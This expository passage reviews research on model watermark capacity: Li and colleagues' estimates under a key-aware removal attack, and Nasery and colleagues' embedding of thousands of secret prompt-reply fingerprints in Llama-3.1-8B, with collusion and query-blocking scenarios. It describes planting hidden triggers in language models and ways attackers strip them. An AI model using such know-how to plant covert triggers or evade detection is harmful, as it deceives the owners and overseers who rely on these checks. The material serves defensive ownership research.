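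No formula gives the capacity of a real network, so Li and colleagues estimated it with a severe attack. Their thief knows the owner's key, has 10% of the training data, and trains the stolen copy to give a different random message. They recorded how bit errors and accuracy changed during this training and used the results to calculate the capacity. The table gives their estimates for CIFAR-10 and a 1,024-bit identity, a length they took from a digital signature standard:

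| Scheme | Bits needed, $\Delta$ = 1 point | Bits needed, $\Delta$ = 3 points | Accuracy lost to embedding, $\Delta$ = 3 points | Bits needed with repeated verification, $\Delta$ = 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 1,600 | 3,600 | 0.42 points | 1,800 |
| ST-DM | 3,900 | at least 8,192 | at least 0.79 points | 7,400 |
| MTLSign (activity in hidden layers) | 1,300 | 1,900 | 0.24 points | 1,750 |
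| Content | 1,500 | 4,100 | 0.36 points | 2,500 |
| Exponential Weighting (ordinary photographs as triggers) | 1,800 | 5,000 | 0.43 points | 4,400 |
| Frontier Stitching | 1,450 | 2,800 | 0.25 points | 2,050 |

The researchers read three bits from each predicted label in a trigger set, so the 4,100 bits for Content would take nearly 1,400 triggers. ST-DM needs by far the longest message here because the attack erases its watermark so easily, although it held slightly more bits than Uchida and colleagues' scheme in an unmodified network.

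The real requirements are probably higher. A stronger attack would lower the capacity, and the estimates fell when the thief had 20% or 30% of the training data. The formula also assumes errors are random, but a thief who knows the key can choose which bits to reverse. No code with a useful number of messages can guarantee recovery when such a thief reverses more than a quarter of the bits, although the formula still gives a positive capacity at that point.

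Repeated verification, the last column of the table, recovers some of the lost bits without changing how the owner embeds the watermark. A thief who wants to keep the model accurate will stop changing it soon after the test fails, so very similar models may still give the right message. A judge with access to the weights could read the message from many noisy copies of the model, as Bansal and colleagues do with triggers, and take a majority vote for each bit. For models that the judge can only query, Li and colleagues trained a generator to alter the key, which has a similar effect, and their judge reads the message 100 times. Repeating the same reading would not help, because the errors the thief caused would be the same every time.

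This halved the message length for Uchida and colleagues' scheme at three points, but it hardly helped MTLSign. Li and colleagues also report lower embedding losses, which are harder to trust because the embedding should be identical however many times the message is read. For Uchida and colleagues' scheme at 1,600 bits, they give a loss of 0.30 points with a single reading and 0.20 with repeated ones. In another version, they also trained the network to give the right message under altered keys. This often shortened the message further but usually raised the embedding loss, so they recommend changing only the verification.

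*PTW* (2023) describes a fast way to watermark pre-trained image generators. An attacker with access to the weights and less than 0.3% of the training data removed the watermark with almost no effect on image quality. By Li and colleagues' definition, such a watermark has almost no capacity against an attacker who has the weights, however long its message is.

### Thousands of secret replies in one language model

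A language model has billions of weights, so it should have room for many pairs of secret prompts and replies. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports embedding 24,576 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B with no significant loss of performance. Earlier schemes had embedded at most about 100. When the prompts were natural English and the replies were random words, performance dropped sharply beyond 256 pairs.

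The improvement comes mainly from choosing replies that the model already finds plausible. For each prompt, such as the first part of an ordinary sentence, the owner does the following:

1. Rank all possible next words by the probability that the unmarked model gives them.
2. Set aside the most likely words, which together account for 80% of the probability.
3. Draw the secret reply at random from the next three words on the list.

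The reply makes sense but is uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4% before embedding. Teaching it changes the model less than teaching an unrelated word would. During training, the owner also pulls the weights back towards their original values and mixes in ordinary text, which protects the model's performance.

The results for 1,024 prompts show how fidelity and robustness compete. The performance score is an average over six standard tests, and the last column gives the share of replies that survived fine-tuning on Alpaca:

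| Replies | Performance protected during embedding | Score | Replies that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random words | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible words | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible words | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Plausible replies do better on both measures. With these replies, protecting performance raises the score by 3.1 points but lowers survival by about 20 percentage points, because the model learns each reply less firmly. Nasery and colleagues got a slightly better compromise by simulating a thief's fine-tuning while embedding the replies. This took more computing power, but 99.3% of the replies survived at a score of 58.7.

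The share of replies that survives fine-tuning also falls as the number of replies grows. Just over 60% of 8,192 replies survived the same fine-tuning, compared with about 77% of 1,024. That still left about 5,000 replies from the larger set, far more than the roughly 790 from the smaller one.

An owner needs many prompts because a host who sees a secret prompt during one check can block it afterwards. Nasery and colleagues therefore assume that each prompt works only once. Since the owner draws each reply from three candidates, an unrelated model matches it with probability at most one third. By Hoeffding's inequality, requiring 60 matches in 100 prompts then keeps the false positive rate below one in a million. If 77% of the replies survive, such a check almost never misses a copy, and 1,024 prompts are enough for ten checks. If only 60% survive, as in the model with 8,192 prompts, the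 same threshold would miss nearly half of all copies. The owner could instead use 200 prompts and require 104 matches, which would catch about 99% of copies. The 8,192 prompts would then be enough for 40 checks, which is only four times as many checks from eight times as many prompts.

The limit of one third is very cautious, because most unmarked models gave the secret reply a probability well below 10%. Drawing from more candidates would lower the limit. Performance stayed roughly level with up to ten candidates but dropped with much larger numbers, because the replies became less plausible. Larger numbers alone may not help against a host who interferes with the answers, since Nasery and colleagues later defeated this watermark, Perinucleus, on every query.

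Extra prompts also help an owner who gives differently marked copies to different customers. If every prompt belongs to only one copy, several customers can pool their copies, send each query to all of them, and refuse to answer whenever the replies differ. Nasery and colleagues therefore assign each prompt to a random subset of copies, so that some prompts produce the same secret reply in every copy the group holds. The owner then counts how many of the observed replies match each customer's copy and accuses the customer with the most matches.

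In a simulation with 2,048 copies and groups of three customers, this method identified a member of the group almost every time if the owner had more than 2,048 prompts and put each into about a quarter of the copies. Each copy then holds about 500 secret replies, of which about 29 appear in all three members' copies. The number of prompts needed grows slowly with the number of copies but very quickly with the size of the group. By the researchers' formula, protecting against groups of four takes about 25 times as many prompts as protecting against groups of three. They expect large groups to be rare, because the members would have to run all their copies for every query.
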